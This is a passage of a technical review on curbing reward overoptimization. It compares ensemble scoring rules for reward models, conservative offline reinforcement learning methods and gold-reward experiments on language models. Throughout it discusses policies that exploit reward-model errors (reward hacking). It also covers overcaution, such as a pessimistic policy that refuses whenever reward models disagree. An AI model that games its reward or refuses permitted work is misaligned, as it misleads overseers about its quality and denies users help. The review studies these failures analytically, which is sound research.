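The change can reverse the choice between two answers. Suppose the scores for an ordinary answer have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and those for an unusual answer have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected minimum for each answer is as follows.

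| Members | Ordinary answer | Unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

With three or five members, the minimum rule scores the unusual answer higher on average, and with ten it scores the ordinary one higher, even though the answers and the quality of the reward models are the same. An experiment that compares ensembles of different sizes under the minimum rule therefore changes the degree of caution as well as the number of reward models. Under a variance penalty, the weight stays fixed as the ensemble grows, and extra members only make the estimate more accurate.

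These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. For independent draws from any distribution, *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) shows that the expected minimum is at most (k − 1)/√(2k − 1) standard deviations below the mean, which is 0.89 for three members, 1.33 for five and 2.06 for ten. The minimum of a particular set of scores can be further below the mean. Answer B's lowest score is almost exactly two standard deviations below its mean, the furthest that one score out of five can be. When one member scores an answer far below the others, the minimum rule therefore penalizes that answer much more than the average multiple of 1.16 suggests.

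Correlated errors shrink the distance, because the shared part of the error shifts every member's score, including the minimum, by the same amount. If the errors of every pair of members have a correlation of ρ, the distance is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and taking the minimum of ten members is then less conservative than taking the minimum of three independent ones.

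### The worst case for an answer and for a whole policy

The minimum rule takes the lowest reward model score separately for each answer. The alternative is to average each model's scores over all the policy's answers and take the lowest average.

Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 0, another scores them 0 and 2, and a policy gives each answer half the time. Taking the lower score for each answer and then averaging gives the policy a value of 0, while averaging each model's scores first and then taking the lower average gives it a value of 1. Now add a dull third answer that both models score at 0.5. The first method favours always giving the dull answer, while the second favours giving each of the other two half the time.

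The second method is never more conservative than the first, because each model's average is at least the average of the per-answer minimums. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar lemma for a single reward model with uncertain final-layer weights. As in pessimistic maximum likelihood, the adversary may choose any weights within a distance b of the fitted ones. If it chooses once for the whole policy, the penalty is b times the suitably weighted length of the average feature vector of the policy's answers. If it chooses separately for each answer, the penalty is b times the average length of the feature vectors, measured the same way. The average of several vectors is never longer than their average length, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel,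 so the whole-policy penalty is never larger than the per-answer one.

The lemma's proof compares two penalties built from the same set of possible weights. It doesn't cover the variance of an ensemble's scores, although Zhang, Ton and colleagues state the lemma as a comparison with the penalties in earlier work on ensembles. A less conservative method is also not necessarily better. They base their training algorithm, AdvPO, on the worst case over the whole policy, and experiments are needed to judge how well it works.

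The two methods are also safe under different conditions. The per-answer minimum is safe if every answer has at least one reward model that doesn't overrate it, even if that model differs between answers. The worst case over the whole policy is safe if a single model's average for the policy isn't too high. In the example, both zeros might be correct, with each model detecting a hack that the other misses. The mixed policy is then worth 0, which matches the per-answer minimum, while the other method overrates it by a full point.

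*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addressed the same choice before it arose for language models. In its simulations, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer forgot to consider. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, samples several rewards that are plausible given that evidence, and chooses the route whose lowest score across those rewards is highest.

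Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that choosing the worst reward afresh at each step, though more conservative than choosing one for the whole route, was substantially more robust in their tests. They suspect this was because they used few samples. For the whole-route method to work, a single sampled reward has to give the worst case for every kind of terrain at once, while the per-step method needs only one such sample for each kind. An ensemble of five reward models is also a small sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

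### The need for a common zero

Both kinds of worst case compare scores from different models, so they depend on the constant that preference data do not determine for each prompt. In the earlier example, this constant was enough to reverse the choice between A and B.

Eisenstein and colleagues settle the constant with their extra loss term, a regularizer. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the full loss to minimize is

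−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the extra term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the scores away from zero.) Adding a constant c to both scores leaves the first term unchanged but adds 2c to the sum in the second. Training therefore settles on the constant that puts the midpoint of the pair at zero. When annotators have compared three or more answers to a prompt, all the pairs can sum to zero only if every score is zero, so the term also narrows the gaps between scores slightly. That is a reason to keep η small. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant and need no such term.

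The regularizer acts only on the training prompts. For a new prompt, each reward model extrapolates its own zero, and these zeros may differ. Subtracting each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt is more direct and cancels the constant exactly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues do this, though their stated aim is to prevent excessive pessimism.

The choice of reference strongly affects which option a worst-case planner chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if one option's reward is defined as zero, the planner will choose that option unless the alternative scores higher under every sampled reward. The five scores show the same effect.

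| Zero point | Minimum rule | Variance penalty, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | A | A |
| Answer A | A | A |
| Answer B | B | B |
| Midpoint of A and B | A | B |

With A as the reference, A scores 0 and B's lowest score is −1.5. With B as the reference, B scores 0 and A's lowest score is −1.2. The reference wins both times because the five models disagree about which answer is better. If each model's zero is instead set midway between its scores for A and B, its score for B is the negative of its score for A. The two answers then have the same variance, so a variance penalty lowers both equally and B still wins on its higher mean. This case is extreme, since the answers a policy writes are seldom the pair used to set the zero point, but it shows that the effect of a disagreement penalty depends on where the developer sets zero.

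Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their robot. The first was its starting position, which makes it stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. The second was the average features of what it would have encountered in the training environment, and the third was a measure of the total reward available across all possible routes. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map, and the team expected the right choice to vary with the situation. For a language model, refusing might be the counterpart of staying put. If refusals were the reference answers, a strongly pessimistic policy would tend to refuse whenever the reward models disagreed about whether an answer was better than a refusal.

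### What averaging provably removes

The mean rule has no zero-point problem, since a constant added to one model's scores raises the averages of all the answers to a prompt equally. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) also proves a convergence theorem for the rule. The theorem assumes that n reward models are drawn independently from some distribution, such as the models that a training procedure could produce with different random seeds. Let R_n be the average of their scores, and let r̄ be the average over the whole distribution. If the rewards are bounded, the expected difference in true reward between the policy optimized for R_n and the policy optimized for r̄ shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√n.

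The proof rests on a bound for any two reward functions r and s. If π_r and π_s are the best policies for them under the same KL penalty, and r* is the true reward, then

|E_π_r[r*] − E_π_s[r*]| ≤ C_β × SD(r*) × ‖r − s‖

Here SD(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward over the starting model's answers, and ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between r and s over the same answers. Averaging n independent scores shrinks the typical distance between R_n and r̄ in proportion to 1/√n, and the theorem follows.

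The limit is the true reward of the best possible policy only if r̄ equals r*. Suppose each model's error for a kind of answer consists of a shared 0.5 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four models reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.5, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.1, but the shared 0.5 remains. Models trained on the same preference data share any error that comes from those data, however many random seeds the developers use. Monteiro Paes and colleagues connect this to the shared errors that Eisenstein's team observed, but ran no ensemble experiments themselves.

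In the worst case, the constant in the bound is e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. If M is 1, the constant is about 7 when β is 1 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1. The theorem therefore establishes how fast the effect of the independent errors shrinks, but not whether five models are enough under a light KL penalty.

None of this applies to the minimum rule. As the ensemble grows, an answer's minimum score approaches the lowest score that the training procedure could produce for it, not r̄. The gap between that lowest score and the true reward may differ greatly from one answer to another.

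If every answer has at least one ensemble member that doesn't overrate it, choosing the answer with the highest minimum score provably loses at most the gap between the best answer's true value and that answer's minimum score. No one has proved that reward models trained on the same preferences meet this condition. If each model independently overrated a given answer with a probability of 80%, all five members of an ensemble would overrate it 33% of the time, and all ten members of a larger one 11% of the time. A policy that searches thousands of answers would still find many that all ten overrate, and adding members that share the same error doesn't help. Even when adding members makes the condition more likely to hold, it can weaken the guarantee by lowering the best answer's minimum score. It is also unproved that choosing by the minimum yields a higher true reward than choosing by the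 mean.

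## Experiments in offline reinforcement learning

Many of the experiments that test whether caution helps in practice use simulated robots. In this kind of offline reinforcement learning, the data are a fixed log of past behaviour, and each entry records a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation.

### Why errors compound

Most of these methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and following the current policy afterwards, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ for each step of delay. For every entry in the log, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

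r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. The log may contain no example of a′, in which case its value is an extrapolation. The policy also learns to pick actions with high values, so a′ tends to be an action that Q overrates. The overestimate enters the target for (s, a) and spreads from there to earlier situations. If every step adds an error of 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the errors build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99), which is 10.

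*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an online learner would discover an action was overrated by trying it, which an offline learner can't do. Q-learning also trains partly on its own predictions, so repeated updates can spread the error to its estimates for other actions. A reward model for language-model answers can overrate an answer too, but it is trained on human choices, so the error doesn't spread to its scores for other answers in this way.

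Much of the evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of logged data. In its best-known tasks, three simulated robots (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah) have to run forwards. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

### Penalties for the unfamiliar

One approach learns a simulator from the log and distrusts it where it is uncertain. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward:

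r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and u measures uncertainty about what happens next. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the procedure. Several networks first learn to predict the next situation, each from its own resample of the log. The learner then uses these networks as a simulator to generate imaginary experience and trains a policy on the penalized rewards. The guarantee resembles the coverage results for bandits. If u bounds the simulator's true error, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the simulator is accurate. Disagreement among the networks is only a heuristic for that bound.

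MOReL, another method from 2020, builds the pessimism into the simulated environment. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this pessimistic model discourages the policy from leaving known regions.

MOPO's penalty has the same form as an ensemble penalty on a language model's reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with PPO for use on real robots. But the penalty can reduce performance. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the logged data contains expert behaviour. This could be due to too large a penalty or a poor estimate of uncertainty.

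Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs neither a simulator nor an ensemble. It adds a term to the training loss for the value function:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

Minimizing this term lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the log. Kumar and colleagues proved that, when α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. The bound applies to the policy's average value, not to every action, because the term can inflate the values of logged actions. Kumar and colleagues also report that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially on logs that mix several kinds of behaviour.

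CQL penalises an action more the rarer it is in the log, however good the action is. In the theorem, if a policy always takes an action that makes up a share p of the logged actions in a situation, the deduction there is α(1/p − 1). That is α for a share of a half, 9α for a tenth and 99α for a hundredth. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's scores on two robots fell as the proportion of random behaviour rose in logs that mixed random and expert behaviour. The deduction for expert actions grows as they become rarer, although having fewer expert examples to learn from may also have lowered the scores.

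### The minimum over many value functions

An and colleagues wanted to penalize unfamiliar actions only when their values were uncertain. They started from a standard online algorithm that trains two value functions and uses the lower estimate, and they increased the number of value functions. They used the minimum estimate both in the training target and in the score that the policy maximizes. The table shows some of their results, including those for a task in which a robotic hand learns to position a pen from 25 human demonstrations.

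| Method | Hopper, mediocre data | Pen, human data | Average of 18 running datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the log | 54.1 | 25.8 | 49.9 |
| Minimum of two | 0.8 | 4.3 | 16.2 |
| CQL | 61.9 | 35.2 | 73.7 |
| Minimum of many | 100.3 | 9.5 | 84.5 |
| Minimum with diversification | 101.6 | 52.1 | 85.2 |

The minimum rule performed far worse than imitation when it used two value functions. When it used many, it beat CQL, which is less selective in its caution, by about 11 points on average and chose a wider range of actions.

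The hopper tasks, however, required 200 to 500 value functions. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the expected minimum of 500 is about three standard deviations below the mean, so part of the effect of adding members was to make the rule more conservative.

An and colleagues attributed the need for so many ensemble members to the members' similar estimates for unfamiliar actions. Training brings the members' estimates for logged actions close together. If an action differs from a logged one by a small distance k in some direction, each member's estimate changes by roughly k times its slope in that direction, so the variance of the estimates is roughly k² times the variance of the slopes. When the slopes are nearly equal, the estimates for unfamiliar actions in that direction are also nearly equal, whether or not they are right, and taking the minimum penalizes those actions very little.

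An and colleagues' remedy adds a loss term that penalizes each pair of members for having similar slopes at logged actions. This reduced the number of members needed for the hopper tasks to below 50, with a slightly higher average score. On the hopper dataset that needed the most members, memory use fell from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes. The change also raised the score on the pen task from 9.5 to 52.1. An and colleagues suspect that the plain minimum did badly on that task partly because the dataset has only 5,000 entries.

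### Why the members need separate targets

In that method, all the ensemble's members learn from the same target, which includes the lowest of their estimates. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that shared pessimistic targets can make the final estimate optimistic.

For example, suppose the networks estimate the value of a new action by taking the value at one logged point and subtracting twice the value at another. If the members' errors at these points are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, their estimates for the new action should have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. With shared targets, however, training has already replaced the disagreement at each point with a deduction of 1. Extrapolation applies the same weights to these deductions, giving a total deduction of 1 − 2 = −1. This raises the estimate for the new action by 1, even though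 it is more uncertain than the values at the logged points.

With independent targets, each ensemble member uses its own estimate of the next situation's value, and the learner measures disagreement only at the end. The final spread therefore reflects the errors each member has accumulated over all the steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks, the resulting penalty is never negative. With shared targets, 221 of 1,000 simulations of small random problems gave at least one estimate an optimistic bonus instead of a penalty.

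Their own algorithm trains the ensemble members separately and has the policy maximize the mean of their estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation, usually four or eight. They tested it on mazes in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only near the goal, so the learner has to piece together a route from aimless runs. Ensembles of 64 members scored 72.6 and 71.4 in the two largest mazes, where the best earlier results in their comparison were 39.6 and 47.5. Versions whose members shared training targets failed completely in the mazes, with either 4 or 64 members, though their code differed from the original algorithm's by only two lines.

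Training ensemble members on separate targets doesn't make their errors fully independent, because they all learn from the same dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that disagreement between members could be unreliable when that dataset contained only expert behaviour. With no examples of bad actions, the ensemble could not predict which actions were bad, and the algorithm needed an added CQL-style penalty.

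### Measured harm from too much caution

In the mazes, Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that leaving out that added penalty was better than giving it too much weight, except when there was only one value function and so no disagreement to use. On the running tasks, the minimum rule with shared targets matched their algorithm with 4 ensemble members, but enlarging the ensemble to 64 significantly reduced its performance on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues did well with larger ensembles, perhaps because they chose the size separately for each dataset.

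Low value estimates can also cause harm that appears only later. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained policies offline and then continued training them online. On a robot-arm pick-and-place task, the policy trained with CQL began the online phase about as well as those trained with other methods, but then lost much of its skill and needed a large amount of new experience to recover it.

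The scale of CQL's values caused the drop in performance. Suppose the policy's usual action is truly worth 10 but CQL values it at 1. During online training, the learner tries an action worth 4 and estimates its value correctly. Because 4 is more than 1, training shifts the policy to the worse action. The policy recovers only after new data bring the estimate for the usual action close to 10. In the experiment, performance recovered as CQL's values rose to their true range. The low values had done no harm offline because every alternative was underestimated too.

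Cal-QL stops lowering a value once it falls below what the logged behaviour earns. If that behaviour is worth 6, the estimate for the usual action stays at 6 or above, so the action worth 4 no longer looks better, though an action worth 7 still might. This one-line change outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks. It doesn't always prevent the loss. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) reports an initial drop with Cal-QL too, followed by recovery, and suggests that some drop may be unavoidable when the policy meets situations outside its log.

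### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A high score on these benchmarks doesn't prove that a method estimated rewards well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in the logs with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents in all. On several hopper and walker2d datasets, strongly pessimistic algorithms still learned to run well, and in a few cases did better than with the correct rewards.

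The way the logs were collected explains this. A hopper's run ends when it falls, so the longest runs in the log are also the best ones. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything outside the data, and ending a run early takes it there. It therefore prefers behaviour that can continue within the log for a long time, which for a hopper means not falling. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can do well if either the rewards are correct or the data are biased towards good behaviour, and that this result covers MOPO and MOReL.

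The effect disappeared when the data lacked such a bias. On halfcheetah, where all runs have the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. They also did worse than agents trained with correct rewards on logs that mixed many policies, because such logs offer many ways to stay within the data. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on walker2d.

Hopper and walker2d supply 12 of the 18 datasets in An and colleagues' average. Some of the success of conservative methods on D4RL may therefore come from staying close to good data rather than from recognizing false rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, which would help distinguish these two explanations. They also warn that data can be biased towards bad behaviour, and pessimism may then give bad results even with the right reward.

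### Conservative training followed by online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that training a language model more cautiously offline led to more reward hacking once it began learning online. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model offline with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A coefficient β sets how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point, and they used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Each version then trained online on school mathematics problems, with an ensemble of three smaller reward models scoring its answers. The damage score, which sums over training how far growth in learned reward exceeded growth in accuracy, rose with β from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

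This is weak evidence for the claimed effect. The paper tests only three settings and gives a single damage figure for each, with no margin of error. Three numbers fall in ascending order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation is not statistically significant, although the paper reports that it is. The strength of the KL penalty during online training also depended on β, so the experiment doesn't isolate β's effect during offline training.

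The damage score also has problems. The gap between learned reward and accuracy was negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means accuracy had grown more than the learned reward, the opposite of reward hacking. The score ignores negative gaps. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million. Each quantity is divided by its starting value, so a gap that large suggests that one of them started very close to zero. If it was accuracy, almost any later correct answer would make the gap very negative, and the run would register no damage. The low score of 31.1 could then be a product of the formula.

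The proposed explanation has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β reduces entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, and that a less varied model finds the reward models' errors faster. But the three versions started online training with nearly equal entropies, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the entropy of the most conservative one then rose slightly. The paper's proof also contradicts the proposition it is meant to support, because it concludes that entropy cannot fall as β rises, while the proposition states that entropy cannot rise.

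The experiment also didn't test conservative use of the ensemble, because the language model trained on the reward models' mean score with no deduction for disagreement. The paper gives a reason to measure how a conservative starting point affects later training, but it doesn't establish that caution increases reward hacking.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a penalty directly against reward hacking, in agents that learn online. The agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each step costs 0.1, and trap squares pay 4 points although the true objective penalizes them. The agent ranks its actions by

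mean value / (1 + λ(α σ_m + β σ_h))

where σ_m is the disagreement among five value functions, σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators, and the other symbols are weights.

On the largest grid, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell from 4,289.5 for a standard agent to 274, a reduction of 93.6%. CQL and two other cautious methods did not reduce trap visits. CQL guards against overrating unfamiliar actions, but these agents had visited the traps many times and valued them correctly according to the rewards they received.

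The test made the traps easy to detect. Singha gave one simulated annotator a noise level of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement among annotators showed which squares to avoid. Real annotators may all be fooled by the same answer and so agree about it. Using only disagreement among the value functions reduced trap visits on the smallest grid from 16.2 to 4, while the full method reduced them to about zero.

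The loss in task return is hard to determine, but it looks large. On the largest grid, the average observed reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Most of that drop is the intended loss of reward from traps, but the agent still made 2.7 trap visits per episode, worth about 11 points, and the penalty for taking the maximum of 80 steps is only 8. An agent that also collected 10 points at the goal would average well over 1.23, so this one probably reached the goal rarely. On the smallest grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, which is exactly the penalty for using all 40 permitted steps without reaching the goal. The observed return in the same test was 9.1, about what an agent would receive for walking directly to the goal, and the two figures are difficult to reconcile.

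Singha also reports that values of λ above 10 reduced exploration and final returns. On walker2d, the cautious agent's return was about 110, while the ordinary agents reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher returns to exploitation of the simulator and regards 110 as a sign of stable walking, based on a separate policy trained to avoid jerky movements. If some of the higher returns came from legitimate fast walking, part of the difference is return lost to overcaution.

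The formula can also favor uncertain actions. Dividing a negative mean by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so greater uncertainty improves the action's rank. This is a weakness for language models because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the same penalty could discourage uncertain answers to one prompt and encourage them for another.

### What carries over to language models

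Reward models that each learn directly from preference labels don't have the problem with shared targets, but they can still share errors from the labels.

These ensemble sizes don't transfer well to large reward models. An and colleagues could fit 500 value functions into 5.1 gigabytes because each was tiny, while a single reward model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision. Sharing most of a network among the members would save memory, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did with reward models. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried this with value functions, but it failed in the mazes for most settings. That is a reason for caution about shared networks, though the result may not carry over to reward models, which give single scores rather than long chains of estimates. The diversification method would also need changes, because it compares slopes over continuous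 movements and text consists of separate tokens.

The problem that Cal-QL addresses could recur when developers collect new preferences during training. If a familiar good answer has a heavily reduced score and a newly tested mediocre one has an accurate score, the policy may switch to the mediocre one. No experiment described here tested this in a language model.

The survival instinct likely has a counterpart when training begins from a good model. A policy that stays close to that model will give decent answers even if the reward model is poor, so a penalty on ensemble disagreement may help simply by keeping the policy close. To show that the ensemble detects false rewards, an experiment has to compare a policy trained with the penalty to one that stays equally close to the starting model without using disagreement.

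## Language-model experiments with a simulated human judge

The robot experiments leave open whether disagreement between reward models detects false rewards or only keeps a policy close to its starting point. Testing this in a language model requires a measure of true quality at many stages of training, and human ratings at every stage would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model to simulate the human judge.

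### The gold-reward design

The simulated human judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and its score, the gold reward, was treated as the true reward. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it preferred the one with the higher gold reward. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons. These proxies learned from the gold model's preferences as an ordinary reward model learns from people's. The researchers trained the policy only against a proxy but recorded both scores, so they could see where overoptimization began.

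Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold reward for each method of optimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

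The curves describe the data but don't follow from a theory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted those win rates about equally well.

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also proved an upper limit for a simplified model in which the rewards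 of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 24%. Aouad and colleagues tested no ensembles, but the limit holds however the learner uses the comparisons, so in this model it applies to an ensemble too. Training five reward models on the same labels can reduce the waste of information but can't add any.

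### Five reward models that differ only in seed

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the gold-reward design with public models to test ensembles. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and preference data. The policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. In some experiments, the team reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same labels with different random seeds.

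The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles using any of the three scoring rules reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Overoptimization never occurred with the minimum rule or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

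The improvement would look smaller to a user comparing answers than it does in the percentages. In the noisy case, the ensembles' answers had a higher gold reward than a single model's on about 58% of prompts.

With PPO, the two conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its final gold reward was then much lower. This comparison is close to the control that the robot experiments lacked. If the conservative rules worked only by keeping the policy close to its starting point, the larger KL penalty should have worked about as well. The comparison isn't exact, because the policies ended at different distances from that starting point.

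Two further tests used the 44-million-parameter proxies and a coefficient of 0.01. The benefit persisted when the team reversed 35% of the labels, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed near its peak when training with 25% label noise continued for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

Choosing the best single reward model beforehand would not have been a substitute for the ensemble, because loss on held-out data did not predict which members would be safe to optimize. The five members' losses differed slightly, but optimizing against the one with the highest loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against some with lower losses did.

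### What caution added to averaging

Even without caution, an ensemble can help by averaging out random errors, so comparing a conservative rule with the mean rule measures how much caution itself helps or hurts. Coste and colleagues report how often each rule's final policy achieved a higher gold reward than policies that used a single reward model. The table gives these win rates with 25% label noise.

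| Proxy size and method | Mean rule | Variance penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7M, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% | 3.6 |
| 44M, best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% | 0.4 |
| 1.3B, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| 7M, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% | 8.2 |
| 1.3B, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% | 6.9 |

The minimum rule performed much like the variance penalty. Its results were 58.3% for best-of-n using the 44-million-parameter proxies and 57.9% for PPO using the smallest proxies.

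For best-of-n, averaging produced most of the benefit. With the largest proxies, the mean rule's win rate was 22.3 points above 50%, and the variance penalty added another 1.5 points. For PPO, caution produced more than half of the benefit, perhaps because PPO moved the policy further from the reward models' training data. The PPO figures are less certain, with standard deviations of three to four points across the five single-model opponents.

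None of these comparisons shows that caution lowers gold reward. However, in the main PPO comparison, with the 44-million-parameter proxies, Coste and colleagues gave each rule the KL coefficient that produced its best final gold reward, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. With noisy labels, this coefficient was 0.1 for the mean rule and 0.01 for the conservative rules. The conservative rules would probably keep some advantage in practice, since they matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL coefficient the team tried.

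### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five scores during PPO training. With clean labels, the variance started low and nearly tripled under the mean rule, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher. It then grew to about 2.5 times its initial value under the mean rule, and to about 1.2 times under a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1.

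The growth under the mean rule fits the explanation that a policy drifts towards answers that some members overrate. The small increase under the variance penalty is weaker evidence, because the policy was trained to keep the variance low. It could have done this by avoiding hacks or by finding answers that all five members overrate equally. Telling these apart requires the gold reward, which was higher under the penalty in this experiment.

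Coste and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.5 for their main best-of-n results, where it did best, but most reasonable values gave similar final rewards. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member usually added little. Under the minimum rule, some of the gain from adding members may come from larger ensembles being more conservative.

### One network with three heads

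In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested the less compute-intensive kind of ensemble, a shared network with three final layers, or heads. The reward was the lowest of the three heads' scores. The policy and the reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

Under PPO with a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model largely prevented the fall and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. It needed only one pass through the preference data, while each separate model needed three. Sharing a network worked better here than in the robot mazes, where most shared versions failed.

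This supports using ensembles in general more than it supports using them conservatively. Ahmed and colleagues did not train a policy on the heads' mean score, so some or all of the improvement may have come from combining three scores. They chose three heads partly because they read Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from the fourth.

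### Larger policies and other judges

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, obtained a less favourable result with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, and their ensembles used four reward models of up to 2.7 billion parameters that differed only in seed. They report that most of the methods they compared with their own still overoptimized, and they criticize the ensembles for failing on unfamiliar answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Coste and colleagues, who also saw some overoptimization until they added a KL penalty. The two ensemble rewards that Dai and colleagues define don't include one.

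They also measured how a reward model fails on unfamiliar text. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. The share of unsupported answers rose during ordinary PPO training. In one set of comparisons, a single reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers but 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones.

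All four ensemble members may have overrated long answers. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote answers close to the maximum length, as ordinary PPO did, while the minimum rule led to shorter ones. If all four reward models favoured length to a similar degree, the variance would stay low and the penalty would have little effect. A penalty weight that was too small could also explain the long answers.

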